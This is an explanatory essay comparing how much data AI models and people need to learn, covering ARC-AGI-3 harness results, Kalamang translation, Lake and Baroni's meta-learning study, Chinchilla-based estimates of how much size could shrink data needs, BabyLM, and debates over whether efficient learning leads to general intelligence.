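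Even the material may be less new to the models than it looks. Developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train models on them. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test, which used still grids instead of games. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. People also bring relevant practice, and Dubey and colleagues showed how much that helps in a video game. So the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game may be new to both people and models, but the kind of puzzle may be familiar to both, and nobody has measured how familiar it is.

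### The same model with different tools

The software around a model can change its ARC-AGI-3 score as much as replacing the model does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the private games in July. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues got a bigger improvement from the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to the model's parameters. Part of the rise came from reruns, which a person couldn't match because they can play a game for the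 first time only once. The team reran, with more reasoning, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. But reruns alone are unlikely to account for a rise of 82 points.

Tools of this kind don't always carry over to new games. The ARC-AGI-3 report describes software that researchers built while looking at three public games. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different game. When a tool contains its designers' ideas about how to play, the score partly measures what people had already learned about such games.

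Results from much smaller models also count against size as the main explanation. ARC Prize says one prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on local hardware. Its developers, Tufa Labs, credit their progress to better base models and the model's ability to process images, and say that hand-made tools made results worse. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. The winner of the 2025 contest used a 4-billion-parameter model and scored 24% on a private set.

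A larger network may still be one reason GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard set-up, but the two also differ in training and in how they reason. Results on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, suggest that reasoning in particular matters. Scores improved little through years of larger models and more training data, and rose quickly only when reasoning models arrived. As of March 2026, models without reasoning still did poorly on it.

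### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* to test whether a model could learn a language from materials in its prompt. The materials were a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One of the researchers, who didn't know Kalamang either, studied the same materials and took the same test.

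The scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation by comparing short runs of letters, with 100 as a perfect match. The best model scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In February 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could process the whole grammar at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

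This test comes closer than most to having a model and a person learn something new from the same source, because Kalamang was unfamiliar to both and they had the same pages. But one person with an interest in linguistics can't represent people in general. Their learning conditions also differed, since the model had the text in its input for every sentence, while a person has to remember it or look things up.

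Despite their equal scores, models and people differed in what they used. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the models' improvement came from the examples, and the explanations added little or nothing to translation. An ordinary translation program fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

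A person who reads that a certain ending marks the object of a verb can apply the rule to a word that appears in none of the examples. A model that mostly matches new sentences to translated ones may score as well as a person on sentences like those in the book, but fail on a rare construction that the book explains but barely illustrates. Measuring this difference would require a test of such constructions and a group of human learners. It would also help to count the example sentences, because the "one book" contains a sizeable training set.

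The effect of model size is hard to assess here too. Gemini 1.5 could process far more text at once than the earlier models and came from a different developer, so nobody can attribute its better result to the number of parameters alone.

### Learning that makes the same mistakes

Lake and Baroni (2023) compared errors as well as scores in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They studied systematic generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. For example, someone who learns what "to photobomb" means can immediately understand "photobomb twice".

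They gave 25 people a set of instructions in invented words, each with a row of coloured circles as its meaning. Some words stood for colours, and others for operations on colours:

```
dax           -> RED
lug           -> BLUE
wif           -> GREEN
lug fep       -> BLUE BLUE BLUE
lug kiki wif  -> GREEN BLUE
```

People studied 14 examples of a made-up language in which "fep" means "three times" and "kiki" swaps the things on either side of it. They then had to work out the meaning of ten new combinations of words, some longer than any in the examples, and got 80.7% right.

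Their mistakes followed patterns. They sometimes gave every word exactly one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. They also sometimes kept the circles in the same order as the words, so that "lug kiki wif" became blue and then green. Both are sensible guesses about an unfamiliar language.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, on a long series of such puzzles. The words changed their meanings from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to use each puzzle's examples rather than remember earlier answers. On the puzzle that people had solved, the network got 82.4% right. The researchers presented the task to GPT-4 in different ways, and its best score was 58%.

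The network's score almost exactly matched people's, but its errors were only roughly human-like. It made the same kinds of mistakes in different proportions. Giving each word one circle accounted for 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's. Keeping the circles in word order accounted for 13.8% of the relevant errors for the network and 23.3% for people.

The network learned those mistakes from its training data. Lake and Baroni wanted to reproduce human behaviour, so some of the answers they trained it on contained the kinds of errors that people make. This is a legitimate way to model people, but it makes the similar errors weak evidence of a similar learning process. They would be stronger evidence if the network had never trained on human mistakes.

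People and the network also had very different preparation for the puzzle. People had never done one like it but had a lifetime of experience with language, while the network knew no language but had practised on about 100,000 puzzles of the same type. Both saw the same 14 examples, so they needed the same amount of new data for this task, but the total amount each needed, including earlier preparation, is hard to compare. The network also failed at kinds of generalisation that its practice hadn't covered.

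The result shows that even a small network can learn new combinations of this sort from a few examples. GPT-4 was far larger and did worse. The small network did better because it had varied practice on the right kind of task, as did the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many regression problems. But the small network can do only this puzzle, whereas a person can go straight from it to a card game or a new recipe.

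## Could size alone close the gap between human and machine data needs?

Size alone probably can't close the gap. Frontier language models train on roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. According to the best-known formula for how loss depends on size and data, making an efficiently trained model infinitely large would cut its data needs by a factor of only seven or eight. But the gap in training data isn't a clean measure of learning ability, because models and people start with different knowledge and end up able to do different things.

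### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words in 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

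10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000.

Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is a generous rounding. He also counts each word as one token, and correcting for that would lower both ratios by about a quarter. The gap is so large that neither point matters much.

His figure for people fits the best recordings available. In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton team recorded young children at home for most of their waking hours. One child's recordings contained about 10 million tokens of speech a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 180 million by age 18.

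The figure for models is harder to interpret because it measures how much text developers used, not how much a model needed. GPT-3 processed about 1,500 times the human total, and DeepSeek's largest V4 model about 165,000 times. Developers used more text for the newer model because text was cheap, not because the model was a hundred times worse at learning. Another reason, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains, is that building a smaller model and training it on more text saves money once developers count the cost of running it.

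People and models also learn to do different things. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do, though the 18-year-old can do plenty that the model can't. Even the small GPT-2 seems to be better than people at predicting the next token, the task used in pretraining, according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the writer Gwern. By that standard, people need more data than models do. The figure of 50,000 comes with no stated task or target score.

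### What children learn from a few million words

A fairer test gives a model the same amount of language as a child and looks at what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest held since 2023, does this. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child has encountered by age 13.

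Models did better in the first contest than the ratio of word totals would suggest. The winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, as Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. The winners were small networks, so their success came from a better design and training method rather than size. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but most gained little. However, the contest's tests mainly cover grammar and language understanding, and a model can do well on those without being able to hold a conversation.

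In an interview reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers begin producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. He says that if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator ...". This is an expert's summary, not a new experiment, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, but no BabyLM result contradicts it.

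Raviv and colleagues tested an earlier stage, the learning of speech sounds and first words. They put cameras and microphones in 15 homes and have so far modelled eight of the children, with between 6 and 27 million recorded words per child. They trained a separate network for each child from random parameters. One part of the network learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. Each network trained on its child's recordings in order, one day at a time.

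The networks' vocabularies grew at about the same pace as the children's. On a checklist of 649 common words, each child and its network passed nine milestones, from 10% to 90% of the list, an average of 22 days apart. The networks' learning depended heavily on the amount of speech they received. For a child the paper calls Coral, a network that received 30% of each day's speech learned only 80 of the words in two years, and one that received 10% learned none.

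At the end of each simulated day, Coral's network also processed a sample of speech from earlier days, which the team compares to the way sleep strengthens memories. The network needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 exposures to each day's speech, and with five or fewer it learned hardly any words. So a child-sized amount of data was enough, but only with far more processing than a single pass.

Some of the agreement in timing between the networks and the children comes from fitting, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates separately for each child. They also counted a word as learned if the network could confidently predict its sounds in at least 15 places. That doesn't require knowing what the word means, as a child does when she fetches a cup on request. The networks also heard clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts,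 without the background noise of a home. The study shows that everyday speech contains enough structure for a simple learner to pick out sounds and word forms, but it doesn't test whether the same learner could learn grammar or meaning.

### The saving from infinite size

Larger networks need less training data to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest model able to reach the same loss. This comparison overstates the advantage of size, though, because a network only just big enough to reach a certain loss must get all the improvement that data can provide, which takes an enormous amount of data.

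A formula from 2022 allows a more careful calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. They named one of the resulting models Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by the same name:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third for having too little data. A, B, a and b are fitted numbers.

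Patel uses this formula to ask how much data a developer could save with unlimited parameters. The answer takes four steps.

1. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can have 1% more parameters by giving up 1% of the tokens. The extra parameters shrink the second term by about a%, and the lost tokens raise the third by about b%. At the best split these two changes cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
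2. The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. With infinitely many parameters, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then grow to fill the whole amount without raising the loss. The new, smaller dataset D′ satisfies B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which makes the saving about 8.5. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the original paper and found that these estimates fitted it poorly. Their corrected values, about 0.348 and 0.366, give a saving of about 7.1. The corrected values also match the design of Chinchilla more closely. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected values, the size penalty at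 the best split should be 1.05 times the data penalty, and for Chinchilla it is 1.08 times. Under the original values, it should be 0.82 times but is 0.51 times, which would put Chinchilla far from the best split.

Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore slightly high, but his conclusion holds. Cutting data needs sevenfold would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 7,000-fold. The constants A, B and E cancel out, so the reduction is the same for a small efficient model as for a huge one.

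A network the size of a brain would reduce data needs less than an infinite one would. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and that current frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Under the corrected formula, making an efficiently trained model 20 times larger cuts its data needs by a factor of about four.

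### Models that train past the efficient ratio

The calculation assumes the efficient split of about 20 tokens per parameter, but many models are trained on far more. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). In such a model, nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the size penalty, so removing that penalty saves much more data. If r is the size penalty divided by the data penalty, the data needed falls by a factor of (1 + r)^(1/b). The table applies this formula to several models, using the corrected constants.

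| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 7 times |
| Llama 3, small version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 170 times |
| DeepSeek-V4, all parameters | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 8 times |
| DeepSeek-V4, parameters used per token | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 80 times |

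Most of the large data saving for the small Llama comes from a finite increase in size. The formula predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 640 billion tokens, 23 times fewer than the small Llama was trained on. Going from there to infinite size would reduce the data by the usual factor of seven, to 90 billion tokens, which is still 450 times the human total.

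The two rows for DeepSeek's model show how uncertain such figures are. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that use all their parameters on every token, which DeepSeek's model doesn't, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the saving would be nearer eight or 80.

### What happens with 200 million tokens

There are better reasons to distrust the formula at the extremes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 16 billion parameters, trained on at least several billion tokens, with each piece of text mostly used only once. The formula also ignores overfitting. When data is scarce, a large enough network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, whereas in the formula adding parameters always lowers the loss.

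Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text, the same number that Patel gives for a person, but set no limit on computation. With the usual training methods, loss rose if they repeated the text too often or made the network too big. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much stronger regularisation fixed this. Regularisation means any technique that discourages memorising. The team used weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, and the largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as size increased, and the team could estimate the loss of an infinitely large network.

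They also tried ensembling, which means training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The table shows the lowest loss they estimated for each approach and how much more data the usual methods would need to match it.

| Training method | Lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Usual methods, best size | 3.75 | none |
| Strong regularisation, infinite size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
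| Strong regularisation, infinitely many infinitely large networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows rely on extrapolation, but the models the team trained came fairly close. A single network with 1.4 billion parameters reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and five of them together reduced it by a factor of 3.75.

These results bear more directly on the question than the Chinchilla formula does, and they give less support to the idea that size alone could close the gap. With the right regularisation, the loss quickly approached its limit as networks grew. On the fitted curve, the loss is 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for infinitely many, so a brain-sized network of this design would be barely better than one that runs on a laptop. Averaging three networks with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the estimate for a single infinite one.

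These methods also seem to reduce the data needed by a fixed multiple. When the team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, loss fell at about the same rate with every method as the data grew. Even with the best method, halving the avoidable loss would take roughly 19 times as much text. Patel suspects that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The gains in this experiment were equivalent to having five times as much text, but they didn't move the models onto a different curve.

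Other recent work has found further ways to reduce the amount of text models need. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites a 2023 result that models can go through the same text up to four times and benefit almost as much as they would from fresh text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that models benefit from more repetition if they update their parameters after smaller batches and each pass joins the documents together in new combinations. Both changes make it harder for models to memorise long stretches of text.

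The gains can be larger when a model has already learned a lot. Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on one pass through the full 73-billion-token dataset scored 39.2%. Developers had little reason to look for ways to use less data while new text was plentiful, but that is changing. Kim and colleagues estimate that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

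### Does prior knowledge explain the gap?

Defenders of current methods reply to Patel that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. An untrained network starts with random numbers, while a teenager learning to drive already understands roads, objects and other people's intentions. On this view, the teenager's 20 or 30 hours of lessons are equivalent to fine-tuning after 16 years of pretraining.

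Dubey and colleagues found good evidence that prior knowledge matters when they disguised a video game. Once people could no longer recognise ladders, keys and enemies, they were far slower and explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

But that prior knowledge also needs explaining, because people learned about ladders from experience too, within a few years. Prior knowledge explains why an adult learns a new game quickly, but it can't explain why the total is only 200 million words, since that total already includes everything the adult has heard or read since birth. Defenders therefore need a source of knowledge outside the word count, and they propose the senses and evolution.

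### Sensory data

Children see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 57 times as much data as a language model's training text contains. He assumed 2 million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours, for a total of 1.15 million gigabytes.

That rate is probably too high. Measurements of guinea pig retinas, published in 2006, suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre in people, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things. With those corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300,000 gigabytes, roughly four times the storage size of a 40-trillion-token training set. If the text is compressed, the ratio is about 15. So by this measure, children receive more data than language models do.

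Patel instead puts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 10 to 100 billion, models would still need 100 to 10,000 times as much data. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert seeing into tokens. Gwern argues that the raw data rate is meaningless because most of what the eyes send is predictable from what they sent a moment earlier. For example, someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives gigabytes of visual data but learns nothing from it.

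The abilities of blind and deaf people are strong evidence that the number of bits a person takes in isn't what matters. Vision makes up more than 99% of the raw sensory data by some estimates, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. Sensory experience may still be important, because a blind child still handles a cup, drops it and hears it break. A learner might get as much from a small amount of well-chosen experience as from a great deal of text.

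Some researchers think the important difference is that children choose their own experiences. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Professor Rowland says that children "seek out experiences and dynamically adapt their learning in response". In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern is sceptical because children often make unhelpful choices, such as watching the same video hundreds of times or pressing buttons more or less at random when they explore a new game. Gwern also notes that, at the time of writing, training on robot data had not improved models' performance on other tasks, while language models had helped robots considerably.

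### Evolution and the small genome

Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the result of any equivalent of pretraining that evolution might have done over hundreds of millions of years. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the total is about 750 megabytes. Patel says 3 gigabytes, and the smaller figure strengthens his argument. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 6,000 times as much as the genome. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and most of it has nothing specifically to do with the brain.

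So people can't inherit anything like a trained network, but they could inherit the rules for building and training one. These rules could include how brain regions connect, what a baby finds rewarding, and when each ability develops. Patel accepts this, and compares evolution to a search for good training settings and goals.

A short set of rules can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, just as knowing that a graph is a straight line reduces the number of points needed. In a 2026 experiment, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* trained language models on patterns that simple random rules had generated on a grid, before training them on any text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later learning from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much web text. A program of a few pages could generate the patterns, so the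 knowledge they contain would easily fit in a genome. But the benefit was modest, and nobody has found a compact set of rules that reduces the data needed by a factor of thousands.

Patel also argues that evolution can't account for the amount of data a model needs to learn one more skill. Even after pretraining, he says, developers need large numbers of experts to teach a model each new professional skill.

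### Brain size

Perhaps people also learn from little data because their brains are such large networks. The brain has perhaps 100 to 150 trillion synapses and receives very little data, while developers have trained comparatively small networks on huge datasets. Evolution couldn't lengthen childhood indefinitely to supply more data, but it could grow more neurons.

The formula and the 200-million-token experiment both suggest that size is a minor part of the explanation, at least for networks like today's. Making a network 20 times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of about four or less. Synapses and parameters are also only very loosely comparable. In a 2021 study, an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single simulated neuron from the cortex, so a synapse could be equivalent to many parameters, or much of the neuron's complexity may do nothing useful.

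Gwern proposes a theory in which size helps only when combined with a different kind of training. In this theory, the brain is a vastly oversized network that learns in large, noisy steps from a small amount of varied data. It performs badly for years and remembers few details, but eventually finds solutions that generalise well. Kim and colleagues' results give the theory some support, because their oversized networks became useful only after the team changed how they trained them. But this reduced the data needed by only a factor of two or five, and Gwern considers the theory unlikely. Some people also grow up with half a brain after surgery in early childhood and do surprisingly well, which is hard to explain if size alone lets the brain learn from so little data.

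Size may matter more in self-driving cars, one of Patel's other examples. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training. But the network has to fit on the car's computer, and Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. Like the small Llama, a model of that size needs more data to make up for being small.

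### Practising in the imagination

The remaining candidate is a different way of learning that uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. A system with one can simulate actions and learn from the predicted results, so it can learn a lot from a little real experience.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learned 26 Atari games this way, with about two hours of play on each. Its typical score was higher than the human testers', and it beat them on 15 of the games. It failed completely on some of the others. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000. People already know to look for clues, but the system had to come across points by chance before it could learn what to look for.

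Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Earlier systems used about 100 times as much data and did worse. These savings are much larger than any achieved by making models bigger. But they come from games with fixed rules, and nobody has built a world model general enough to do the same for the full range of tasks that language models perform.

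### A missing algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the gap is real and that size has little to do with it. He agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving with all of Waymo's data is unfair, so he proposes giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds before its 30 hours of driving lessons. He says the result would not be a competent driver, because otherwise someone would have done it already, and it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

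Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, and that this would explain its efficiency. He rejects the idea because brains differ from such models in too many other ways. They keep learning throughout life, plan using a model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. He expects researchers to find a much better algorithm eventually, and guesses that it could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like "one consumer gaming GPU". He bases that guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on how little data it needs.

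His critics agree that something is missing but expect it to be something already known, such as world models, replay or continual learning. One of them gives a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 about a 60% chance of being able to learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. They also point out that almost every known way to learn from less data requires more computation. Kim and colleagues trained five large networks instead of one, the Princeton networks went over each day's speech 25 times or more, and most of the computation in world models goes to imagined practice. If that pattern continues, a system that learned from as little data as a child does would need more computing power than today's models use for the same amount of text, and a gaming chip would not be enough.

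Byrnes replies that replay and imagined practice don't settle the comparison with people. Someone going over a memory or playing chess in their head mostly isn't taking in anything new, so replay uses up a person's waking time. A computer can replay a day's experience 30 times before the next day begins. No one knows whether the sleeping brain does something equivalent, or how many times.

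## Is human-like learning a step on the way to general intelligence?

Human-like learning could lead to general intelligence, but AI systems may not need it to get there. By late 2026, models had proved famous mathematical conjectures even though they train on far more text than any person reads. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach can work for skills with little training data, and the answer affects how fast AI will progress.

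### The argument in five steps

The argument that links few-shot learning to general intelligence goes like this:

1. Larger models perform better when given a few examples.
2. They do so because they learn better from the examples.
3. This improvement will continue until models learn as efficiently as people.
4. Learning new skills from little data is central to general intelligence.
5. So scaling leads to general intelligence, by way of human-like learning.

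No single source makes the whole argument. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, comes closest to making the first three steps. Gwern was struck that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples although nobody had designed it to. Gwern argues that neural networks become "more human-like" and much more sample-efficient when they are very large and trained on varied data. The scaling hypothesis is that intelligence needs only simple units and learning algorithms, applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale.

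Gwern also suggests why scale would have this effect. A network can lower its loss a little by memorising common sums, but the internet contains too many to memorise. With enough data, learning arithmetic becomes a more efficient way to predict them. Similarly, training on a huge variety of tasks would eventually favour a general method for learning new ones. Raventós and colleagues later found a similar effect in small transformers, which began to learn new rules only once their training included enough different tasks.

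The fourth step comes from Chollet, who doesn't endorse the rest of the argument. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* even gives a reason to doubt the second step, warning that developers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough training data.

Supporters of scaling can also argue for general intelligence without mentioning human-like learning, and nostalgebraist set out their case in 2021. Supporters say that loss will keep falling as developers add data and computation, and that it could in principle fall to the level of the true randomness in text. They argue that a model that predicted text that well would need most human abilities, since the text includes mathematics textbooks and debates between economists. They also say that models become noticeably smarter with each affordable increase in scale. This argument doesn't require a model to learn from few examples, so the scaling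 hypothesis could be true even if the five-step argument fails.

The evidence only partly supports the first two steps. Few-shot gains tended to grow with model size in the GPT-3 family, but several newer families don't show this pattern. Larger models are usually better at learning new labels from a prompt, though much of their advantage on ordinary tasks comes from what they already know.

### Will models learn as efficiently as people?

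Whether the third step is true depends on which data we count. The best models of late 2026 have already matched people on some unfamiliar games, if we count only the practice a new task takes. But models remain far less efficient than people when we count everything since training began, and extra size alone would close only a small part of that gap.

The game results don't show that increasing size alone will close the gap with people either, since better memory and tools produced some of the largest gains. Even a steady improvement with size might be too slow to matter. Suppose a person needs 10 examples of some task, a model needs 1,000, and each tenfold increase in size halves the number the model needs. Matching the person would take between six and seven such increases, or a model about 4 million times larger.

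Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that a competitor can copy good data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so data must be driving most of the progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, because training methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

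### A forecast that scaling would disappoint

nostalgebraist accepted most of the enthusiasts' case in 2021, but doubted that affordable increases in scale would make models much smarter. The post predicted that larger models would mostly "de-noise" what small ones could already do, making their abilities more reliable without adding new ones. They would automate routine language work and be "highly impactful, but banal". Their abstract reasoning would improve somewhat but stay weak compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it".

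The forecast rested partly on how training works. Very bad predictions raise the loss especially heavily, so as models get larger, they use their extra capacity first on whatever they do worst. They should become passable at almost everything while still small, and then improve gradually everywhere, with few sudden leaps. nostalgebraist soon qualified this in a note added in November 2021, which mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Its organisers had shown four tasks as illustrations. Performance on two improved smoothly with model size, but on the other two it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

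The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong. In November 2026, AI models proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which requires highly abstract reasoning.

It is less clear that the forecast was wrong about size. Since 2021, developers have also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem, and have let them reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose rapidly once reasoning models arrived, which suggests that these changes mattered a great deal. Size may have contributed by giving the new training a more capable model to start from, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate the effect of size from the effect of these changes.

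The post contains a possible explanation for what nostalgebraist missed. In nostalgebraist's view, prompting greatly understates what a model can do, partly because a model trained to predict text also learns to imitate writers' mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers directly, and it may have drawn out reasoning ability that prompts had not shown.

### Is learning from little data central to intelligence?

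Chollet treats skill as only the product of intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring it. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty term is higher when the task differs more from what the system has practised. The denominator includes only knowledge and experience relevant to the task, and computation doesn't appear at all.

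The table applies the simplified formula to three invented systems that reach the same skill on an equally difficult task.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Total | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 480 | 500 | 1 |
| C | 480 | 20 | 500 | 1 |

On a few-shot test, C would look like the fastest learner because it needs the least experience. By Chollet's measure it does no better than B, since it started with most of what it needed. A language model that covers many tasks resembles C. The relevant part of its pretraining belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure, whether we call it prior knowledge or experience.

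Chollet also sees general intelligence as a spectrum, measured over a chosen range of tasks, rather than a fixed endpoint. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is also specialised. People find short routes between points on a map almost as well as the best algorithms, but do very badly when asked for the longest route. He recommends using human abilities as the reference point because they are the ones we care about and can assess, but sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit.

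*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An expert who has stopped learning new things can still solve hard problems, and most people would call that intelligent.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged the claim by six approaches, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

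| What the definition counts | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Level on a scale of depth and breadth | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague | No yes-or-no answer |

One researcher made all these judgements, and some already look dated. The judgement on efficient learning relied on ARC results from 2025, and the best models have since passed the human baseline on a later version of the test. But the disagreement between definitions doesn't depend on the scores. If general intelligence means doing most of what people can do, efficient learning is one way to achieve it, and there may be others.

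### What a model keeps after a session

People usually remember what they learned at work the day before, but language models usually don't. A model's activations last only as long as the session, and Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers fix its parameters before release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories.

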